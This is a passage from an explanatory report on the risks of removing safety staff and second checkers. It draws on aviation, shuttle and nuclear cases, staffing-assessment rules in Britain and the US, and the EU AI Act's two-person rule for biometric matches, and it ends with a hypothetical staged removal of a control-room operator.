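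After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route, and later asked the FAA to mark danger spots on pilots' charts. The FAA did neither. It rejected the markings because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring. But the tower's controllers said they felt comfortable reporting concerns.

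The NTSB gave more weight to the ignored warnings than to the combined positions. Its statement of probable cause began with the placement of the route and the FAA's inaction, and listed the workload of the combined positions later, among "additional causal factors". The NTSB found that the positions should have been separate, and that a second controller "might" have given the helicopter a better and earlier warning. But even with a second controller, the route would still have left about 75 feet between a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude and an airplane landing on runway 33.

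### The loss of *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the space shuttle *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and punched a hole in the heat shield on the left wing. The Center for Public Integrity's *NASA's failure to ensure safety in human space flight* (2008) describes the piece as the size of a briefcase. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gases destroyed it over Texas and all seven astronauts died, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Shuttle report calls for NASA overhaul*.

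Foam had broken off the tank on most earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. This repeated the normalisation of deviance seen 17 years earlier with *Challenger*. During the mission, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers therefore had to argue that the wing might be dangerously damaged, without the pictures that could have shown it.

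NASA had also put the burden of proof on critics before the *Challenger* accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) cites the earlier commission's finding that a contractor had to show that launching would be dangerous, when NASA should have asked for evidence that it was safe.

There were also clear warning signs in staffing. Over the previous decade, the shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA had cut the workforce and handed some responsibilities, including safety oversight, to contractors. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reports that the workforce also fell by 40% in the 1990s.

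The safety office that NASA set up after *Challenger* never received the direct authority over safety that the commission had recommended. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that budget cuts had left the safety system short of resources, people, independence and authority. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it.

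NASA's leaders also cited past success. In September 2001 William Readdy, a senior official, testified that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five, and spoke of its "record of success". The shuttle flew 87 missions safely between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of *Columbia*. By the rule of three, that record cannot rule out a loss rate as high as one in 29 at 95% confidence. By February 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is about one in five, so such a run could easily happen without any improvement in safety.

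The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It traced the causes only "in part" to the political and budget pressures of the 1990s, and that caution seems right. Someone who had warned in 1996 that the cuts would lead to a disaster would have watched the shuttle land safely for seven years. The warning might have been correct about the risk, but managers would have had little reason to believe it.

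### How well the signs predict accidents

Much of the research on leading indicators uses surveys of safety climate, meaning how employees see their employer's safety policies, procedures and everyday practices. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled 11 results covering about 450 work groups. Groups with a better safety climate tended to have fewer injuries afterwards, with a correlation of −0.24, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one.

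A climate survey only weakly predicts injuries at any single workplace. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 groups with a worse-than-average climate would go on to have more injuries than average, compared with 50 if the survey had no predictive value. The strength of the relationship also seems to depend on the workplace. The researchers estimated that the true correlation ranged from −0.65 to +0.18 across settings, so in some places a survey may predict nothing.

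Injuries also predicted later survey scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but the two estimates are too uncertain to support that ranking. The reverse effect still matters because many studies survey employees after the injuries have happened, so a poor score may be a reaction to an accident rather than a warning of one.

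The surveys also predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so an old survey is a poor guide. Of the topics they covered, employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor.

These figures may understate how useful the surveys are. A US government audit suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. A workplace where people are afraid to speak up could have a terrible climate but very few recorded injuries, which would weaken the correlation.

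Employers would also find it hard to compare their scores with anyone else's. The surveys that Beus and colleagues examined had between three and 69 questions. *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019) calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes but finds little consensus on the best way to measure it.

Injury rates, which misled BP before the Texas City explosion, are a doubtful stand-in for the accidents that second operators are there to prevent, because most injuries are much less serious. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) examined more relevant events. It compared employees' survey answers at industrial sites with each site's chemical releases, fires and explosions in the year before the survey and the year after. Employees' views on whether their site prevented backlogs and corrected safety problems promptly were related to releases and to fires and explosions.

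This supports treating a growing backlog as a warning sign, although a well-run site may simply do well on every measure. Most of the other signs have no comparable study. A climate survey doesn't record whether the employer has merged two posts or whether reviewers read what they approve.

### Organisations with the same signs and no accident

As with theories of drift, most evidence for these warning signs comes from organisations that had an accident. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plants have a major accident within five years, and investigators find the signs at nine of the ten. The signs are more useful as warnings if they are rare at the other 990 plants.

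| Share of the other 990 plants with the signs | Accident rate at plants with the signs | Accident rate at plants without them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2% (9 of 405) | 0.2% (1 of 595) |
| 90% | 1% (9 of 900) | 1% (1 of 100) |

The signs are a valuable warning in the first case, even though about 98% of the plants that have them avoid an accident. They are worthless in the second case, but the ten accident reports would look the same in both.

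Investigators also know the outcome, and people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it, which is called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended judged that ending more likely than those who were not told.

The danger of helicopter collisions at Reagan National is easier to see now than it was in 2024. PSA Airlines considered the airport one of its most complex. Its concerns there included airplanes going the wrong way on the ground or entering a runway by mistake, but it had not identified collisions with helicopters as a risk.

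Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. The rate of these instructions is one of the few warning signs that anyone has compared across airports, and it would have pointed investigators away from Reagan National. The rate near the airport was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system does not give these instructions to an airplane descending below 900 feet, and the helicopter route ran at 200 feet. The rate may be low partly because the system could not give instructions at those altitudes.

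### The signs in order of evidence

The ranking below is a judgement that gives more weight to signs researchers have measured directly or compared across many workplaces than to signs known only from accident reports.

| Rank | Sign | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff record checks they have not done | Planted errors show directly how much protection is left |
| 2 | Combined posts become routine | Experiments show that people monitor worse when they have other tasks, and the NTSB found this kind of effect in a real accident |
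| 3 | Backlogs grow | Survey answers about backlogs were related to fires and releases across many sites |
| 4 | Reviews get shorter, or reviewers approve nearly everything | Studies have followed reviewers over time, but cannot easily separate inattention from better work |
| 5 | Safety staff leave or report to the people they check; critics must prove danger | Investigators found these signs before both shuttle losses, but had no comparison group |
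| 6 | People report fewer near misses | A fall can mean either more safety or more silence |
| 7 | Past success is the main argument for a cut | It is poor evidence of safety, but safe organisations use it too |
| 8 | Vacancies stay open, managers renew waivers, or functions have no owner | The evidence comes from individual cases |

A low-ranked sign is weak evidence, and it can move up if the employer measures it well. Near-miss reports, for example, rank sixth on their own. But if voluntary reports fall while automatic recordings show as many close calls as before, the employer has strong evidence that people have stopped reporting.

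The signs often have a common cause, so counting them can exaggerate a problem. One unfilled vacancy can lead a manager to combine two posts, and the person who holds both may fall behind and rush the reviews. A manager who finds all four signs may have only one problem, which a single hire could fix.

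## Rules and procedures for removing a safety role

Some protection has usually gone by the time a warning sign appears. An employer can instead assess a staffing cut before making it, under the same management of change procedure that covers a new pump or valve. Britain's nuclear regulator makes this a licence condition, and HSE, the workplace safety regulator, recommends a method for doing it in chemical plants. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has accepted a plan to halve the proposed control-room crew of a new type of reactor. AI companies face few comparable rules.

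### Condition 36 of British nuclear site licences

Companies that run nuclear sites in Britain must meet 36 standard licence conditions. The last requires them to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any change to their organisation or resources that may affect safety. They must classify each change by its importance to safety and document why it is safe. They do not need permission for every cut, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order them to halt a cut and must consent before they resume it.

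Each company compares a proposed change with its nuclear baseline. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* says a company uses the baseline to demonstrate that its structure, staffing and skills are suitable for managing nuclear safety. According to ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, the baseline should justify the size of the organisation rather than assume the present size is right. Inspectors also check whether the people in post can realistically do their jobs.

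Companies must judge a change by the harm it could do if nothing were done to reduce the risk. Otherwise a manager could assume a new alarm will work, classify the loss of an operator as minor, and so avoid the scrutiny that would show whether the alarm works.

ONR also warns against "salami slicing", or splitting a large change into a series of small proposals. BP did something similar at Texas City, where separate reviews covered the merger of two operator posts and the later addition of a third unit. Under condition 36, a company should consider the combined effect of such changes, monitor each one, and review the result afterwards.

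### The HSE staffing method

HSE commissioned its method because chemical companies were cutting operating crews and it feared that the remaining staff could not handle an emergency. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, describe a test of whether a crew can detect a dangerous incident, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. The test shows when a crew is too small, but it doesn't calculate the right number. An assessment of a proposed cut has six steps:

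1. The company forms a team of experienced and new operators from different shifts, staff who would help in an emergency, and managers who know the plant. One person with suitable technical and human factors skills leads it.
2. The team chooses scenarios that include the worst cases, both for the harm they could cause and for the operators' workload.
3. For each scenario, the team works through eight trees of mostly yes-or-no questions about the existing crew.
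4. It grades training, fatigue, teamwork and other matters on twelve "ladders", each with a line between acceptable and unacceptable.
5. It repeats the assessment for the proposed crew, and the company changes the plan until the rating is at least as good as before.
6. The team assesses the new arrangement again within six months of the change.

One of the trees deals with an operator who leaves the control room. The team estimates the longest absence and compares it with the shortest time in which an incident could become unrecoverable. The team also asks how an alarm would reach the operator, whether there is a backup, and what would happen if the operator fell on the way back. The arrangement fails if no alarm can reach the operator.

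A plant that fails the assessment need not hire anyone. It might install a more reliable alarm or have someone outside the control room call the emergency services. This makes the method more flexible than a fixed minimum crew. But the rule that a change should not lower the rating is strict, because it counts against a plant rated well above the acceptable line even if the plant would stay above that line after the cut.

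The method is still in use. HSE's *Human factors* page calls it essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change, and the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* extends it to automated plants.

### Smaller crews at new US reactors

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US rules required one operator at a reactor's controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set larger minimum crews, based on the big reactors of the time. By then it had also begun to require a shift technical advisor, an engineer who advises the crew during an emergency but does not operate the controls.

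NuScale, a reactor developer, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and one control room. The existing rules would have required as many as 12 operators at the controls, according to the NRC's evaluation in NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021). NuScale first proposed a crew of six, then reduced it to three and dropped the separate technical advisor.

To justify the smaller crew, NuScale put two trained crews through demanding scenarios in a simulator, including accidents affecting several reactors and a large-scale loss of control-room displays. Observers measured the crews' task performance, workload and understanding of the state of the plant. Both crews met every criterion. NRC staff checked that the simulator was realistic and that the crews had not seen the results of pilot tests.

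The simulator results are weak evidence on their own. If both crews ran all three test scenarios, six successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39%. The reactor's design is a stronger argument. ACRS, the NRC's independent advisory committee, notes in its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) that operators can easily shut down a reactor and leave it to cool without pumps. None of the accidents the design has to withstand requires them to act within 72 hours. The committee accepted the crew of three but recommended adding an independent engineer during the first start-up, until the operators had gained experience with several reactors.

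One committee member, Dennis Bley, agreed with the decision. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, he says the NRC's staff dealt well with workload and education but did not consider the value of an advisor who watches without taking part. He cites an experiment at Norway's Halden research centre that placed the advisor at the supervisor's desk, at an adjacent desk or in another room. Researchers saw groupthink, in which a team ignores information that contradicts its shared view, when the advisor sat at either desk but not when the advisor was in another room. Crews preferred to have the advisor in the control room, where the supervisor often used the advisor as an extra operator.

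The NRC's staff discounted the experiment because the groupthink had caused no harm. Bley compared this to NASA's reasoning about the partly eroded O-rings before *Challenger*. He is right that a few harmless simulator runs do not show that groupthink is safe, but the experiment also does not show how often an advisor in another room would prevent an accident.

Since April 2026, new rules called Part 53 have let developers of new reactors propose their own minimum crews. Under the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), reviewers examine what the plant's staff and automation will each do, which tasks are hardest, how the developer has defined each job, and whether tests support the proposed crew. They also check that the minimum is written into something binding, such as the plant's technical specifications. An engineer may advise several plants remotely if the plants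 are similar and the developer has analysed the workload. The engineer needs data like the crew's and a backup means of communication that is unlikely to fail in the same event as the main one. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes.

Part 53 replaces a fixed number with a judgement, so it depends on the quality of the review. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that a 2025 executive order directed the NRC to reduce its advisory committee to the legal minimum and send it only "novel or noteworthy" issues. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that the staff's proposed changes, together with earlier ones, would cut yearly inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245. The NRC would then be checking less itself while giving companies more freedom to cut their own checks.

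### The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act (2024) is a rare legal provision that requires a second person to check an AI system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates.

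The main exception to the two-person requirement covers uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for this group of high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

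The Act's preamble says that one of the two checkers may be the person operating the system, and that automatic logs of their separate checks can be enough. But two people who see the software's preferred match and confidence score may accept the same wrong face, just as two nurses who know the expected dose may miss the same error. A police force or company could reduce this risk by having the second person choose from several similar faces without knowing which one the software picked.

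### What AI companies have promised

AI developers' safety frameworks contain more detail about dangerous abilities in models than about the staff who test for them. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy made one officer responsible for carrying it out, including allocating sufficient resources. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set up an internal group to advise on releases. Neither document set a minimum number of testers or required a risk assessment before the company cut testers.

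Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but the code sets no minimum number of staff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. A company that halved its testing team but left the framework's text unchanged might not have to publish anything.

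An AI company could keep a written baseline, as British nuclear sites do, that lists each safety function, who performs it and who can delay a release. With such a baseline, outsiders could have judged more easily whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team or only reorganised it.

### A staged removal with invented numbers

Suppose a chemical plant wants to remove its second control-room operator during steady operation. The plant first lists what that operator does and names a replacement for each function.

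| Function | Replacement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Notices readings that the first operator misses | An alarm that compares flow in with flow out, and an automatic trip that stops the feed if the level is too high | Simulated faults |
| Helps when several things go wrong | A trained colleague who can arrive within 10 minutes | Unannounced calls, including at night |
| Takes over if the first operator collapses | A device that shuts the plant down if the operator stops responding | Monthly trial |
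| Questions unusual decisions | An engineer in another building with separate displays | Review of recorded decisions |
| Shares the work of start-ups and shutdowns | None, so the second operator stays for these | Not needed |

The plant installs the new equipment and keeps both operators for a six-month trial. The second operator holds back unless the plant approaches a set limit, and records every intervention. In 96 of the 140 interventions, the second operator only answers a telephone or does other routine work. In 38, the new equipment raises the alarm in time. In the remaining six, neither the first operator nor the equipment notices the problem.

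Four of those six cases occurred during start-ups, for which the plant will keep two operators. The other two involved valves that maintenance crews had left in the wrong position, so the plant fits locks and position sensors. Three more months without such a case would be weak evidence that the locks work, because at the old rate of one every three months, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if the locks had no effect.

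In a simulator, pairs of operators with the old equipment miss 6 of 60 faults, and single operators with the new equipment miss 2 of 60. The difference could be due to chance, but at 95% confidence the new arrangement misses at most about 3 percentage points more faults than the old one, which is within the 5-point limit the plant set before the test.

The plant also decides in advance when to restore the post. With two operators, the high-level trip has stopped the feed about once a quarter. The plant will bring the second operator back if the trip stops the feed three times in a quarter, or if the colleague on call arrives late twice. If the rate of trips stays the same, the first threshold will cause a false alarm in 8% of quarters. If the rate triples, the plant has a 58% chance of detecting the increase within one quarter and an 82% chance within two. A lower threshold would detect an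 increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

In months seven to nine, one operator works alone on day shifts while the second waits in the next room. The plant then removes the second operator's post during steady running on all shifts. It keeps the second desk and its screens, and the former second operators work one shift a month at the controls for a year so that they can return quickly. Six months after the removal, someone whose budget does not benefit from the cut reports to staff and the regulator on every trip, late arrival and missed alarm.

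If the cut saves $400,000 a year, the nine-month delay costs $300,000. With another $200,000 for equipment and tests, the procedure uses up the first 15 months of savings. That is affordable for a permanent change, but a manager who expects to leave within three years may resent it.

### The costs of such procedures

A company can complete all the paperwork for removing a safety role and still lose the protection the role provided, as BP did at Texas City. A condition of the removal, such as having an extra operator for start-ups, needs a person responsible for it and a binding rule. For example, the control system could block a start-up until two operators have signed in.

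Heavy paperwork can also discourage useful changes. ONR therefore allows a simpler process at less hazardous sites, and companies can limit the full procedure to posts whose loss could contribute to a serious accident.

Fixed staffing rules can hold back new technology. A rule written for large reactors would have required up to 12 people at the controls of a plant that may need only three. The NRC acknowledges that its old numbers could also be too low for some new designs. Tests of the actual plant avoid requiring too many or too few people, but they cost more, and a regulator may set a standard that almost no applicant can meet. Railroads complained that the US approval process for one-person trains set such a standard.

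The people who want to cut a role often write the assessment. NuScale designed and ran the tests of its own crew, although the NRC audited the tests. Operators have the opposite interest because their jobs are at stake. The HSE method includes both groups, which brings their disagreements into the open but does not settle them. Letting an outsider choose the scenarios would help, because easy scenarios can decide the result before the test begins.

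### Evidence that the rules work

No study seems to have compared accident rates at plants that follow such procedures with rates at plants that don't. Brabazon and Conlin judged their method practical and hard to manipulate, but they relied on a few trial sites and the participants' comments. They also found that accident reports rarely name staffing as a cause. Investigators usually blame equipment, procedures or operator error, and may take the size of the crew for granted. This makes it hard to tell from past accidents whether a staffing rule would have helped.

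The evidence is better for testing a crew with its actual equipment. Brabazon and Conlin describe experiments at Halden and at Finland's Loviisa nuclear power station that varied crew size and control-room design across five accident scenarios. Larger crews appeared more effective in conventional control rooms, where operators had to combine readings themselves. In advanced control rooms, an extra person seemed to add little. But computerised displays increased workload, especially in smaller crews, although vendors had assumed they would reduce it. A company that installed modern screens and cut an operator without a test could therefore have misjudged the effect.

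The Swedish breast-screening trial, which set a limit on harm in advance and checked safety partway through, shows that a staged removal can work. NuScale's three-person crew has not had a comparable test because no NuScale plant is operating yet.
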